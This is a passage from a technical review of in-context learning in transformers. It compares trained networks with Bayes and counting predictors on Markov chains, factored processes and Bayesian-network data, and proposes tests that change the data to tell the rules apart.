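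Some experiments vary sequence length in ways closer to in-context estimation. In *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025), a transformer trained on sequences of length 50 from two artificial grammars could still identify the right grammar in somewhat shorter sequences, but did worse on very short ones. A Bayes predictor would also do worse, because a few symbols often fit both grammars, so without its curve for comparison, the decline does not show a fault in the network. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) reports that contexts had to be long enough in both training and testing, and that 40 examples worked reasonably well for problems with up to 20 dimensions.

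Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026), in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, varied the number of examples from 5 to 80 for a linear classifier with 500 inputs. They validated each model on tasks with the same number of examples as in training. This design shows how accuracy depends overall on the number of examples, but not whether a model does poorly because it learned the wrong rule or because it has too little information to apply the right one.

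Long training contexts show no sign of harming larger systems. *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares tabular models trained with maximum contexts of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096. All were tested with contexts of 2,048, and the strongest was one trained with 4,096. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) reports that a language model further trained on synthetic tables, within a limit of 32,000 tokens, could still use contexts of up to 131,000. Both papers measure accuracy on practical tasks where the true graph is unknown, so their results cannot show which rule the models use.

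### A grid of training and test lengths

All the controls fit into one experiment that trains networks at several lengths, tests each network at every length, and plots the results beside those of every rival. The table gives the expected accuracy of three rivals on variable 3 at the four corners of this grid of training and test lengths. These values assume mid-band entries, random tables and a coin toss when no example matches. The Bayes predictor has the same accuracy as graph-based counting, and its log loss is about 0.63 nats at N_test = 5 and 0.53 at N_test = 400. A network that still predicts as it did at its training length could match that accuracy but have a higher log loss, because its predictions would be underconfident when N_test is larger than N_train and overconfident when N_test is smaller.

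| N_train | N_test | Graph-based counting | Full-table counting | Parents ignored | What it would mean if the network did worse than graph-based counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 64% | 61% | 60% | Training did not find the graph. Noise, a stalled curriculum or too few updates could be the cause. |
| 5 | 400 | 77% | 77% | 65% | If the network did well at N_test = 5, it cannot handle the new length. If it did badly there too, the failure began in training. |
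| 400 | 5 | 64% | 61% | 60% | The network may match on every earlier variable, which its training barely penalized, or it may depend on having many examples. |
| 400 | 400 | 77% | 77% | 65% | The network ignores a parent or matches too softly. Success here would not separate the two counting rules. |

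## Shortcuts that models learn first or fall back on

A network that ignores a variable's parents at the end of training may have converged on that shortcut, or training may have ended before it learned a better rule. The final scores look the same in both cases, so several groups have compared networks with rival predictors throughout training.

### Following a network through training

The experimenter saves copies of the network, called checkpoints, throughout training. At each checkpoint, the network and every rival predict the same fresh cases, and the experimenter computes the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each rival's probabilities and the network's. The rival with the smallest divergence describes the network best at that point. A plot of these divergences should also show the divergences between the rivals.

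Markov chains are a convenient first case because each symbol has only one parent, the symbol before it. The marginal predictor reduces to single-symbol counting, based on how often each symbol has occurred so far. Graph-based counting reduces to counting pairs, using the symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the current one.

Suppose that in a chain of zeros and ones, a 1 follows a 1 with probability 0.9 and follows a 0 with probability 0.3. In the long run, three quarters of the symbols are 1s, so single-symbol counting predicts a 1 with probability 0.75 at every step. Its excess log loss is 0.166 nats, compared with 0.297 for a uniform guess, so it achieves 44% of the possible improvement over a uniform guess without using the dependency. In a chain that repeats its last symbol, 0 or 1, with probability 0.8, zeros and ones are equally common and single-symbol counting is no better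 than a uniform guess.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, found that transformers learn simple predictors before more complex ones. They trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains with two or three states, drawing new transition probabilities for every sequence. The outputs were close to uniform at first, then close to single-symbol counting. The loss then barely improved for a long time before dropping quickly, as the network came close to the Bayes predictor. During this drop, the outputs' divergence from pair counting fell while their divergence from single-symbol counting rose, which is better evidence of a change of rule than the loss curve alone.

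The same experiments show that a transformer can be too small to move past the shortcut. A one-layer transformer never switched from counting single symbols to counting pairs. When each symbol depended on the previous two, a transformer with three heads per layer counted single symbols, then pairs, then triples, but transformers with one head did no better than pair counting.

The single-symbol shortcut seems to delay the better rule. Edelman and colleagues trained other transformers on chains where single-symbol counts carry no information, like the second chain above. These transformers learned much faster, even when tested on the original mix of chains.

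Their analysis of a simplified model suggests why. Pair counting needs one layer that attends to the previous position and another that compares symbols. The first training step pushes the second layer towards comparing symbols, but pushes the first layer mostly towards attending to the current position. The first layer starts to attend more to the previous position only in the second step, after the second layer has begun to compare symbols.

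### Recall of training tasks

Edelman and colleagues kept drawing new chains, so their transformers had no fixed set to memorize. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* instead studies training on sequences from K fixed ten-state chains. A two-layer network can then either estimate the transition probabilities from the sequence or identify which training chain produced it and recall that chain's probabilities. Either method can use single states or pairs of states, which gives the study's four predictors.

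To see which method a network resembles, the study averages each divergence over sequences from the training chains and sequences from new chains, with equal weight. Both kinds are necessary because recall and estimation from pairs give nearly the same answer on a long sequence from a training chain, and their answers differ clearly only on new chains.

The outcome depends on the number of training chains.

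| Training chains | What the network resembles as training goes on |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Estimation from single states, then recall from single states, then gradually recall from pairs |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Estimation from single states, then abruptly estimation from pairs, and eventually recall from pairs |
| More than about 7,000 | Estimation from single states, then estimation from pairs, which remains |

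At almost every K, models first learn to estimate from single states, so the independence shortcut is again temporary. But with few enough chains, training ends in recall, which gives the lowest possible training loss and fails on new chains.

#### Why the number of chains matters

The lower threshold depends on which rule develops faster. Recall takes longer to learn when there are more chains, while estimation from pairs appears after about the same number of updates regardless. Once one rule predicts better than the other, the network relies on it more, and the weaker rule receives less of the training signal. To test this explanation, the researchers slowed the learning of estimation from pairs, which roughly doubled the threshold. They then sped up recall by giving part of the network the identity of the current chain, which raised the threshold about tenfold. Near the threshold, the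 outcome also depends on chance. Of 64 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, some learned estimation from pairs early and others had not learned it after 50,000 updates.

The upper threshold is an extrapolation. The network must memorize chains to bring its training loss below the level that estimation from pairs can reach. The researchers measured how long this took after estimation from pairs appeared. The time grew so steeply with K that the fitted curve becomes infinite at about 7,000 chains. A second extrapolation, from the share of chains the network had memorized, gave about 5,000. The threshold probably exists because the network's capacity is limited. In a simplified model of recall, removing one hidden layer from the block that converts the identified chain into predictions lowered the threshold tenfold.

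An intervention supports the claim that these networks recall chains. The researchers took the internal summary a network had formed from one training chain and inserted it while the network was processing another. The network then predicted using the first chain's transition probabilities.

These thresholds apply to one small architecture and one kind of data, so they don't carry over to the networks of Cao and colleagues. But the network in their general-graph experiment is unlikely to have recalled individual tables. Its 128,000 training contexts came from 50,000 sets of tables, so it saw each set fewer than three times on average.

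#### Sequence length

Longer sequences delay the switch to pairs. In the study's theory, the number of updates before the switch grows in proportion to N/log N, where N is the sequence length. Increasing the length from 256 to 1,024 symbols would therefore require about 3.2 times as many updates. Experiments with a simplified transformer and with a nearly standard one agreed with this formula, but the researchers note that more elaborate optimizers and position encodings introduce effects it doesn't include.

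The formula comes from the shape of the loss around the single-state rule. The network improves only if the first layer looks one position back and the second layer compares states, so to a rough approximation a small change in either layer alone gives no gain. A more careful calculation shows two weak but systematic biases in the right direction. One favors looking one position back, because on average a chain is slightly more likely to return to the state it was in two steps before. The other favors comparing states, because a state that often follows the current one tends to have slightly more copies of the current one before it. Both biases weaken as sequences get longer, so the network takes longer to leave the single-state rule.

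This result concerns when the switch happens and does not establish which rule the model ends up using. Slowing estimation from pairs raised the lower threshold, so longer sequences might raise it too, unless they slow recall as much as they slow estimation.

### Describing a network as a mixture of predictors

A network between two stages may not match any single rival predictor, but we can test whether its predictions are a mixture of two. Let M be the prediction of a rule that recalls training tasks, G the prediction of the Bayes predictor for the whole range of possible tasks, and h the network's own prediction. The simplest method is to find the weight w, between 0 and 1, that brings w · M + (1 − w) · G closest to h over many queries. For example, if the probability of an outcome is 0.8 under M, 0.6 under G and 0.65 under h, then w is 0.25 for that query. Queries on which M and G agree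 don't help determine w. The mixture's error on a second set of queries shows how well it describes the network.

Wurgaft and colleagues go further and predict the weight from the conditions of training. They assume that networks favor simple rules and learn from additional data at a diminishing rate, which leads to

log(w / (1 − w)) = γ · t^(1 − α) · ΔL − ΔC.

Here t is the number of training updates, and ΔL is the average training loss of G minus that of recall. The complexity term is ΔC = ln 2 · (C_M^β − C_G^β), where C_M and C_G are the compressed sizes of the code and data that each predictor needs. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the only three free parameters, α, β and γ, to the outputs of checkpoints from 11 training runs, then predicted the outputs under other conditions. An earlier method fitted separate weights for every condition and would have needed more than 900 parameters for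 many of the same comparisons.

They tested the formula on three tasks: predicting the colors of balls drawn from an urn, linear regression, and classification of items. To check the weights, they also measured each network's relative distance from the two predictors,

½ · (1 + [d(h, G) − d(h, M)] / d(G, M)),

where d is a distance between predictions. This is 0 if the network matches G and 1 if it matches M. Its correlation with the predicted weight was 0.99 for the urns, 0.99 for regression and 0.98 for classification. These figures compare two summaries of the network's position between M and G, not the predictions themselves. For the predictions, the paper reports an R² of 0.97 in regression, an agreement of 0.92 in classification and a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns.

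Those are very good results for three free parameters, and the formula also explains why recall can appear late. The complexity term is fixed, so it dominates early in training and favors G. The other term grows with every update, and recall takes over when the two are equal, at

t = (ΔC / (γ · ΔL))^(1 / (1 − α)).

If α were 0.5, halving ΔL would quadruple this time. With more training tasks, recall becomes more complex and its advantage in loss shrinks, so the time grows faster than the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks trained on many tasks still moved slowly towards recall, whereas Raventós and colleagues had reported movement only towards the general rule. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that wider feed-forward layers led to more recall.

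The two accounts of recall differ on what happens with very many tasks. The four-chain-predictor study attributes the upper limit to capacity, so recall would never take over above it. In the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, the wait before recall takes over becomes very long, but it approaches infinity only as M and G become indistinguishable. An experiment that ends after a fixed number of updates could not distinguish between the two accounts.

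#### What a mixture fit cannot show

A weight treats the network as a mixture of two predictors, but the network may not be one. If M gives 0.8, G gives 0.6 and the network gives 0.5, the best weight and the relative distance are both 0, as if the network matched G exactly. The network could instead be using the marginal predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues also plot absolute distances, which would show that the network doesn't match G.

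The fit also depends on which candidates are included. Wurgaft and colleagues apply their formula only after the first part of training, once simpler rules such as a constant prediction no longer describe the network well, so it gives no information about the independence shortcuts that come first. They suggest extending it to the four predictors for Markov chains.

A network can also get a weight between 0 and 1 without containing two separate mechanisms. In the six-example calculation for the two-layer construction, graph-based counting gave 2/3 and the marginal predictor gave 1/2. With the sharpness constant s set to 1, a single attention operation gave 0.55 after rescaling, which would be fitted as 31% graph-based counting and 69% marginal predictor. When results are averaged over queries, a network that follows one rule on half the queries and the other rule on the rest can get the same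 weight as one that blends them on every query.

### A tendency to treat hidden causes as independent

The independence shortcuts described so far concern the symbols a network can see. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) asked whether networks also treat hidden causes as separate. They ran five random processes, or factors, side by side. At each step, three of the factors each produced one of three values, and the other two each produced one of four. They replaced each combination of five values with a single number from 0 to 431. The transformer saw only these numbers, which did not show that there were five factors.

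To predict the next number, a network must track what the sequence so far implies about the state of each factor. Each state is a vector with three components, and normalization leaves two of them free to vary. A network therefore needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions to track the five factors separately, or 3⁵ − 1 = 242 to track every combination. When the factors are independent, both methods give the same predictions.

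Shai and colleagues counted how many directions accounted for 95% of the variation in the last layer's activations. The count started at about 100 and settled at 11. By this measure, the separate representation would need 10 directions and the joint one 135. Even networks wide enough to hold the joint representation learned the separate one. When the researchers varied one factor at a time, each factor moved the activations in directions nearly perpendicular to those for the others.

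A low dimension count doesn't mean that the network fails to account for dependencies. In a second experiment, each factor's behavior depended on the output of the previous factor in a chain, and the network again used about 10 dimensions. It can do this without loss because, once it has the outputs, it can update its belief about each factor separately.

#### How much coupling it takes

In the third experiment, the experimenters made the separate representation lossy by replacing the correct number with a random one with probability ε. This links the network's beliefs about the five factors, because a replaced number is misleading about all of them at once, but it adds no direct link between the factors themselves.

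For example, suppose two hidden bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the network receives the correct pair with probability 0.8 and a random pair otherwise. If it receives two 1s, the probability that both bits are really 1 is 0.85, and each of the other three combinations has probability 0.05. Each bit on its own is therefore 1 with probability 0.9. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives a 0.01 probability that both bits are 0, but the correct figure is 0.05.

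At every noise level from 0.1% to 50%, the transformers first compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions, within hundreds of updates. With noise up to 5%, the final representation differed only slightly from the one learned without noise. At 10%, where about one number in ten was replaced at random, it departed from the separate form and spread into clearly more dimensions, and it spread further as the noise increased. Even at 50%, it was closer to the separate representation than to the joint one.

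Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in preference for separate factors, even when it makes predictions less accurate. The early compression supports their interpretation, since it happens at noise levels where the networks later learn to do better. But there is a simpler explanation for at least part of it. Beliefs about individual factors probably account for most of the achievable improvement, and training tends to make the largest gains first, as it does with single-symbol counting. With ε at 0.05 or less, the remaining gain may be too small to change the network much. Comparing networks on data where the links between factors improve predictions as much as the factors themselves would help distinguish the two explanations. Two kinds of recurrent network also showed a weaker version of the preference, so it isn't specific to transformers.

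This experiment uses a single process with the same rules in every sequence. The context reveals the current hidden states rather than a new set of probabilities, so the experiment is indirect evidence about in-context estimation. Feder and Urbanke's two-part source hides its parts in a similar way but changes their parameters. If the same tendency to keep beliefs separate applies to estimating tables, it should do no harm when the graph is fixed and the rows are independent, because beliefs about different rows then remain independent after complete records are observed. When the graph changes between contexts, evidence that a variable isn't a parent links several rows, so keeping the beliefs separate would lose information.

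### Partial matches as smoothing

A network that has learned to match on a variable's parents can still give weight to examples that match on only some of them. D'Angelo and colleagues show that this amounts to mixing counting rules of different complexity. In the running example, where D has parents A and B, let γ = e^s − 1 (a different quantity from the γ of the mixture formula). Attention with sharpness s then predicts

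P(D = 1) = [γ² · n(D = 1, both match) + γ · n(D = 1, A matches) + γ · n(D = 1, B matches) + n(D = 1)] / [γ² · n(both match) + γ · n(A matches) + γ · n(B matches) + N],

where "A matches" includes examples on which B matches as well. In the six-example case with s = 1, the frequency among exact matches gets 31% of the weight, the two single-parent frequencies get 48% together, and the overall frequency gets 21%. If there are no exact matches, the first term disappears and the other frequencies take over, much as older language models fell back on shorter word sequences when a longer one was missing.

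To imitate the add-one rule, attention has to become sharper as the context grows, because at a fixed sharpness the distortion from partial matches does not fade, whereas the counts that the rule adds become negligible. In the experiments of D'Angelo and colleagues, sequences used five distinct symbols, and each symbol depended on the previous two. Their approximate formula implies that one additional matching symbol should multiply an example's weight by about 8 in a sequence 64 symbols long and by about 85 in a sequence 1,024 symbols long.

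Both the data and the neutral token at the start of the sequence affected whether trained transformers kept using partial matches. When the rows of the transition table were independent, transformers with that token did not use partial matches, because they could smooth their counts by attending to the token, which is equivalent to adding a constant to each count. Transformers without the token used partial matches in this case only as a substitute for that smoothing.

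In other experiments, rows that shared their most recent symbol had similar probabilities. The transformers kept using partial matches even with the neutral token, and they clearly outperformed every rule that added a fixed constant. They gave more weight to a match on the most recent symbol than to one on the older symbol, consistent with how the researchers had drawn the tables. A hand-built transformer with only two adjustable numbers, one for each symbol, did as well as the fully trained ones. Partial matching is part of a good estimate for such data. The tables of Cao and colleagues have independent rows, so any partial matching in their networks would only be a crude substitute for a good estimate.

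### What makes a shortcut last

Networks with enough layers and heads replace single-symbol counting with a better rule if that rule lowers the loss and training lasts long enough. A flat loss curve is weak evidence that a network has settled on a rule, because pair counting appeared suddenly after a long period with almost no progress.

Bayesian networks could produce similar plateaus for a different reason. Each column of the grid contains a whole record, so no layer has to learn to look back one position. But where parents matter only jointly, a small amount of matching barely improves the prediction. Suppose attention begins to favor matches on A and B slightly, with s = 0.1, in a long context where the correct prediction is 0.8. The prediction moves from 0.5 to just 0.5007 for the original table of D, but to 0.515, about twenty times as far, for the milder table, where each parent carries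 information by itself. For small s, the change is proportional to s² for the original table and to s for the milder one, so training on the original table starts with almost no gradient.

More training, by contrast, makes recall more likely. Recall lasts because it has the lowest training loss, and drawing new tables for every context removes that advantage. A model may keep treating hidden causes as independent when the links between them are too weak to affect the loss much. Partial matching lasts when similar rows make it useful or the network has no other way to smooth its counts.

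The longer training runs suggested earlier for the networks that did badly on variable 3 could also be used to track how far each network diverges from the marginal predictor, from a rule for each single parent, and from both counting rules. If a network moved from the marginal predictor to a rule that uses one parent and then to one that uses both, it did badly because it had not trained long enough. If it stayed near one of the simpler rules, the next step would be to train it on tables where the parent it ignores makes a larger difference.

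## Changing the data to see whether the match with Bayes holds

Once a network stops relying on the shortcuts it learned early in training, its predictions are often close to those of the Bayes predictor on new contexts from the training distribution. This is weak evidence about how the network predicts, because many rules do well on typical data, and average error hides the rare inputs on which their predictions would differ.

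A harder test is to change the data in a way the network did not encounter in training. The experimenter keeps the network's weights and the Bayes predictor's assumptions fixed, and calculates how the Bayes predictor and its rivals will respond to the change before measuring the network. The Bayes predictor may do very badly on such data, but a network that has learned the same rule should make the same mistakes.

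Feder and Urbanke ran four tests of this kind on sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The dependency graph is therefore a chain, and the structure a network can use or miss is in the transition table. They drew a new table for each sequence and kept only the type of structure fixed.

In their pair sources, each symbol is a label for a pair of values, and the two values follow independent chains. With eight possible values each, there are 64 labels. A predictor given the assignment of labels to pairs (the encoding) has to estimate two 8-by-8 tables with 112 free entries in total, while one that treats the labels as unrelated has to estimate 4,032. In one version, the encoding never changes, so the network can store it in its weights. The other version, which has 2 × 8 = 16 labels, is the source used earlier to check the large-sample formula. It has a new random encoding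 for every sequence, which the network must infer from the symbols.

In the shared-base source, all 64 rows of the table are distorted copies of one unknown distribution over symbols, the base, in which some symbols are much more common than others. Because the rows share this base, transitions out of one symbol give information about the rows of all the others. A level from 0 to 8, which Feder and Urbanke call depth, sets how strongly the rows depart from the base. At level 0 every row equals the base, and at high levels each row gives extra probability to a few symbols of its own. A control source is built the same way but with a flat base, so transitions out of one symbol give almost no information about the other rows.

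### Finding a hidden encoding

The hidden encoding makes it easy to tell structured from unstructured prediction. The Bayes predictor for this source considers all 259,459,200 encodings that differ in more than the names of the values. For each one, it decodes the sequence into two chains, makes an add-one prediction for each chain and multiplies the two predictions. It averages the results, weighting each encoding by the probability that encoding gives to the symbols so far. An unstructured Bayes predictor ignores the pair of values behind each label and applies the add-one rule directly to the 16 labels.

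The table gives the excess log loss after 1,024 symbols, in bits (one bit is 0.69 nats).

| Predictor | Training sequences | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes, using the pairs | – | 0.038 | – |
| Bayes, ignoring the pairs | – | 0.124 | – |
| Two layers | 6.4 million | 0.143 | 0.134 |
| Two layers | 25.6 million | 0.128 | 0.120 |
| Four layers | 6.4 million | 0.109 | 0.075 |
| Four layers | 25.6 million | 0.107 | 0.056 |
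| Eight layers | 25.6 million | 0.040 | 0.040 |

The eight-layer networks must be using the pairs. Even a rule that was given the encoding but estimated each of the 16 rows separately would have eight free entries per row, or 128 in all. By the large-sample formula, its excess loss would be about 0.09 bits, more than twice that of these networks.

The two-layer result is harder to interpret. These networks had about the same loss as the unstructured predictor, and four times as much training helped only a little. They may be making the same predictions as that predictor, but a network that had partly learned the pairs and used them imprecisely could also have the same loss. Only a comparison of the predicted probabilities would distinguish the two cases.

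Feder and Urbanke point out that size, amount of training and learning-rate schedule all changed between their smallest and largest networks. In the rows with 6.4 million sequences, only size differs, and the four-layer networks did better than the two-layer ones in both runs. Chance also matters, since one of the longer-trained four-layer networks ended with nearly twice the excess loss of the other.

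Not knowing the encoding adds 27.5 bits to the Bayes predictor's total loss over the whole sequence, close to the maximum of log₂ 259,459,200, or 28.0 bits. By the end, the encoding is nearly certain and adds almost no further loss. The eight-layer networks lost about nine bits more in total than the Bayes predictor. Of the lengths tested, the gap between them was widest at 256 symbols, where several encodings are still plausible and the average over them is hardest to imitate. The networks of Shai and colleagues, which learned to keep hidden factors separate, had an easier task in this respect because their encoding never changed.

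### Four predictions made in advance

#### Permuted labels

The test with scrambled symbols, mentioned at the start, used networks trained on the fixed 8-by-8 encoding. Feder and Urbanke gave them pair sequences with the 64 labels swapped at random, keeping the same swap throughout each sequence. The sequences are exactly as predictable as before. But the old encoding now splits each label into two values that no longer follow independent chains, and the Bayes predictor still assumes that they do. As the sequence grows, its excess loss approaches

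H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V).

U and V are the values that the old encoding assigns to the current symbol, U′ and V′ are the values it assigns to the next symbol, and H is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains once the quantities after the bar are known. The formula measures the information that two separate chains cannot use. At level 4, the true uncertainty about the next symbol is 3.108 bits, and the lowest loss two separate chains can reach is 5.345 bits, an excess of 2.237 bits.

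After 1,024 symbols, the Bayes predictor had an excess loss of 2.299 bits, a little above its limit, and the two-layer transformer had 2.309. Two four-layer transformers had 2.300 and 2.305.

This result rules out full-table counting over the 64 labels and single-symbol counting. Neither method depends on which label is which, so swapping the labels would not change its loss, but the swap raised the two-layer transformer's excess loss from 0.066 to 2.309 bits. The result does not rule out any method that decodes the labels and estimates the two parts separately, with or without the right prior, because all such methods approach the same limit. Short sequences are more informative about the prior. After 32 symbols, the two-layer transformer's loss was 0.209 bits above the Bayes predictor's, compared with 0.062 bits for the four-layer transformer. The smaller network had apparently learned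 the right structure but made poorer estimates from limited data.

#### Changed components

Another set of sequences began as ordinary pair sequences, but after 256 symbols one or both chains switched to a new transition table. Neither predictor received a signal of the switch. Because the Bayes predictor treats the two parts separately, its excess loss is the sum of one term for each part. If an unchanged part contributes u and a changed part c, the total is 2u with no change, u + c with one change and 2c with two, so two changes must add exactly twice as much loss as one.

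At 1,024 symbols, changing one part had added 0.173 bits to the transformer's loss, so changing both should add 0.345. Changing both actually added 0.350. Full-table counting would probably fail this test, because changing one part already makes most of its old counts misleading, and changing the other then adds less. But Feder and Urbanke note that any predictor that treats the two parts separately and symmetrically would pass, even if it estimates each part badly.

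With both parts changed, the excess loss was 0.417 bits for the Bayes predictor and 0.416 bits for the transformer. A network that gave more weight to recent symbols would have recovered faster, so the transformer seems to keep counting the outdated symbols in its estimates, as a predictor that expects no change would.

#### A symbol that appears for the first time

Transformers trained on the shared-base source beat a uniform guess even right after a new symbol, whose row of the table has no observations yet. At level 1 with 64 symbols, the Bayes predictor gained 0.799 bits and the transformer gained 0.793. A rule that uses only the counts in the current row could not beat a uniform guess after a new symbol.

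Single-symbol counting could come close to the Bayes predictor, though, because at low levels the overall frequencies resemble the base. Its loss in the same setting was only 0.05 bits higher. At level 8, where each row has its own most likely symbols, the difference grew to 0.211 bits, while the two eight-layer transformers stayed within 0.012 bits of the Bayes predictor. Only 57 of the 256 sequences qualified for that comparison, but the difference is still more than four standard errors. Smoothing rules that fall back on a good estimate of the base, instead of the raw frequencies, would also pass.

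On the flat-base control, the transformer correctly stayed close to a uniform guess, while single-symbol counting did 0.337 bits worse than a uniform guess at level 1. Each of the two sources had its own network, which could learn in training whether other rows are informative. Feder and Urbanke also trained networks on a mixture of three source types, where the network has to infer the type from the sequence. After four symbols, the four-layer versions were within 0.0052 and 0.0025 bits of the Bayes predictor for the mixture.

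#### When copying starts to pay

If a symbol comes up again, a predictor can raise the probability of whatever followed it last time. This copying helps only when the order of the symbols carries information. To measure how much it helps, Feder and Urbanke trained pairs of four-layer networks from the same starting weights on the same shared-base sequences. For one network in each pair, they shuffled everything after the first symbol, so that network could learn how common each symbol is but not which symbols tend to follow which. They then tested both networks on unshuffled sequences. For Bayes, they calculated the benefit by comparing the full predictor with one that uses only frequencies.

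At level 3 and 64 symbols, the Bayes predictor gained 0.262 bits from symbol order and the transformer gained 0.263. The ordered network must therefore be using more than single-symbol counts, but several ways of smoothing pair counts could produce a similar gain.

At level 0, the order carries no useful information, and trying to use it makes predictions worse. Both the transformers and the Bayes predictor showed this loss, but after 32 symbols it was about twice as large for the transformers (0.067 and 0.061 bits) as for the Bayes predictor (0.031 bits). The advance calculation correctly predicted the direction of the effect but not its size.

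### Where the match breaks down

The disagreements were larger with coins. Feder and Urbanke gave a coin with bias 0.4 to the transformer trained only on biases 0.2 and 0.8. The Bayes predictor's posterior converges on 0.2, and its excess loss settles at 0.151 bits. The transformer's excess loss was 0.130 bits after 256 tosses. When the bias switched from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 tosses, the two losses differed by up to 0.174 bits. The transformer trained on all biases stayed within 0.009 bits of its own Bayes predictor in all of these tests.

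A likely reason is that training on two biases almost never includes such sequences. For a coin with bias 0.2, heads in 40% of 256 tosses is eight standard deviations above the average, so the network's output there has almost no effect on its training loss. Training on all biases covers every proportion of heads. The pair networks may have done well on permuted labels for a similar reason, if the counts within each part still resembled counts from some ordinary pair source.

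Feder and Urbanke state that matching the Bayes predictor's loss does not show that a network computes a posterior. They suggest a mechanism in which attention selects and counts the relevant positions, and the feed-forward layers turn the counts into a prediction. For coins that may have any bias, that last step is the add-one rule. A network that had only learned this formula would match the Bayes predictor in every test without representing a distribution over biases.

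### Recovering the beliefs that the predictions imply

Aswadi and colleagues work out what probabilities a network would have to assign to the possible tasks for its predictions to be consistent, rather than comparing the predictions themselves. Their method, predictive Monte Carlo, repeatedly continues a sequence, as described at the start. The network draws each new item from its own predictions, and each completed sequence gives one estimate of the task, such as the frequency of ones.

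Continuations that start without a prompt approximate the network's implied prior, and those that start from a prompt approximate its implied posterior. De Finetti's theorem justifies this. If the probability of a sequence does not depend on the order of its items, for sequences of any length, then the items behave like independent draws from one unknown distribution, and a long enough continuation reveals which one. A related theorem covers Markov chains, where transition counts replace item counts.

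Aswadi and colleagues applied the method to balls drawn from an urn, linear regression and Markov chains. Like Raventós and colleagues, they limited the number of training tasks so that each network could either recall those tasks or learn a general rule. With eight training tasks (four for the chains), the implied prior matched the training tasks in all three experiments. With more tasks, the implied posterior moved from recall towards the general rule. For an intermediate number of tasks, networks first resembled the general rule and later moved towards recall. The earlier findings about recall therefore also held in a stricter comparison. In the urn experiment, with prompts of 16 balls, the shift with the number of tasks appeared in the implied posteriors but not in the predictions.

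When the regression network trained on eight tasks received a prompt from a new task, its implied posterior matched neither recall nor the general rule. This result remains unexplained. Either the network follows some third rule on unfamiliar prompts, or its predictions violate the theorem's conditions and the samples do not represent a posterior. Aswadi and colleagues know of no practical way to check those conditions. The method can still be useful. In *TabMGP*, Ng, Fong and colleagues (2025) applied a related procedure to TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data, and obtained uncertainty ranges with close to the intended coverage.

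An implied posterior describes a network's predictions, not its internal steps. Sampling repeatedly from the add-one rule produces exactly the posterior for a uniform prior, so a network that had learned only that rule would also pass this test.

The method would suit the transformers of Cao and colleagues, which can generate new records one variable at a time. In the running example with parents A and B, one could let a transformer extend a context of 20 records to several hundred and then estimate the table for D from the result. If the transformer uses the graph, the frequency of D for given values of A and B should settle at the same value for C = 0 and C = 1 in every continuation. Under full-table counting, the two frequencies would settle at different values, and the difference would vary between continuations. The frequencies would also show whether the implied table entries stay within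 the two training bands. Because the context grows during generation, the transformer should first be trained on contexts of mixed lengths.

### Matching tests for Bayesian networks

Cao and colleagues varied the number of examples but did not change the graph or move the table entries outside the ranges used in training. A further experiment could test the same transformers on data changed in these ways, after calculating how each rival method would respond.

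The example context has 40 records, ten for each combination of A and B, and C = 1 in half of each ten. D = 1 in eight of ten records when A and B differ and in two of ten when they agree. The query is A = 1, B = 0, C = 1. Ten records match the query on both parents, A and B. Among these, by chance, D = 1 in all five with C = 1 and in three of the five with C = 0. The table shows each predictor's probability that D = 1, before and after three separate changes. The Bayes predictor uses the graph and the training bands of Cao and colleagues. "Soft matching" is the two-layer construction with sharpness constant s = 1.

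| Predictor | Original | C flipped in the query | A flipped in the query | D reversed in records where A and B agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes predictor | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Graph-based counting | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Full-table counting | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Soft matching | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Marginal predictor | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

#### Flipping a non-parent

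Flipping C changes only the answer from full-table counting, which would typically shift by about 0.17 in random contexts of 100 examples. The marginal predictor also passes this test because its answer stays the same, so the experimenter has to flip a parent as well.

Mohammadpour and Franke's small networks passed both checks, even for the set of symbols with cases withheld from training. However, their tables stayed the same throughout training, so the networks had nothing to estimate from the context. Passing with new tables in every context would be stronger evidence.

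#### Changing one table

In the last column of the table, half of D's conditional probability table changes, but the row used to answer the query stays the same. With independently drawn data rows, the Bayes prediction should not change, while the soft-matching and marginal predictions both move to 0.80. This would be a good test for the networks trained on 5 or 10 examples, whose poor results on variable 3 could come from matching that is too soft.

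Changing a table can also reveal the prior. Suppose variable 0, which has no parents, equals 1 in 60 out of 100 records. Counting gives a probability of 0.60, but the Bayes predictor gives about 0.72, because training never included an entry between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.7 fits the records far better than 0.3. If the entry is 0.7, a count of 60 is only about two standard deviations below the expected 70, so similar contexts do occur in training, which makes this a fairer test than the coin with bias 0.4.

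#### Adding or removing an edge

Adding an edge from C to D makes D's probabilities depend on C. Where D was 1 with probability 0.8, the probability becomes 0.95 if C = 1 and 0.65 if C = 0. Where it was 0.2, it becomes 0.05 or 0.35. A Bayes predictor that keeps the old graph averages over C and still settles near 0.8 and 0.2. Its excess loss can't fall below 0.077 nats, the information that C carries about D once A and B are known. With 400 examples, its excess loss would be about 0.08 nats. Full-table counting would have an excess loss of about 0.01 nats, or about 0.03 if it also assumed that every entry lies in the training bands.

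This test is useful for the networks trained on 400 examples, because the two counting rules are hard to tell apart on ordinary data of that length. A network that relies on the graph would do worse on this test than one that matches on every earlier variable, so a high loss would be evidence that the network uses the graph.

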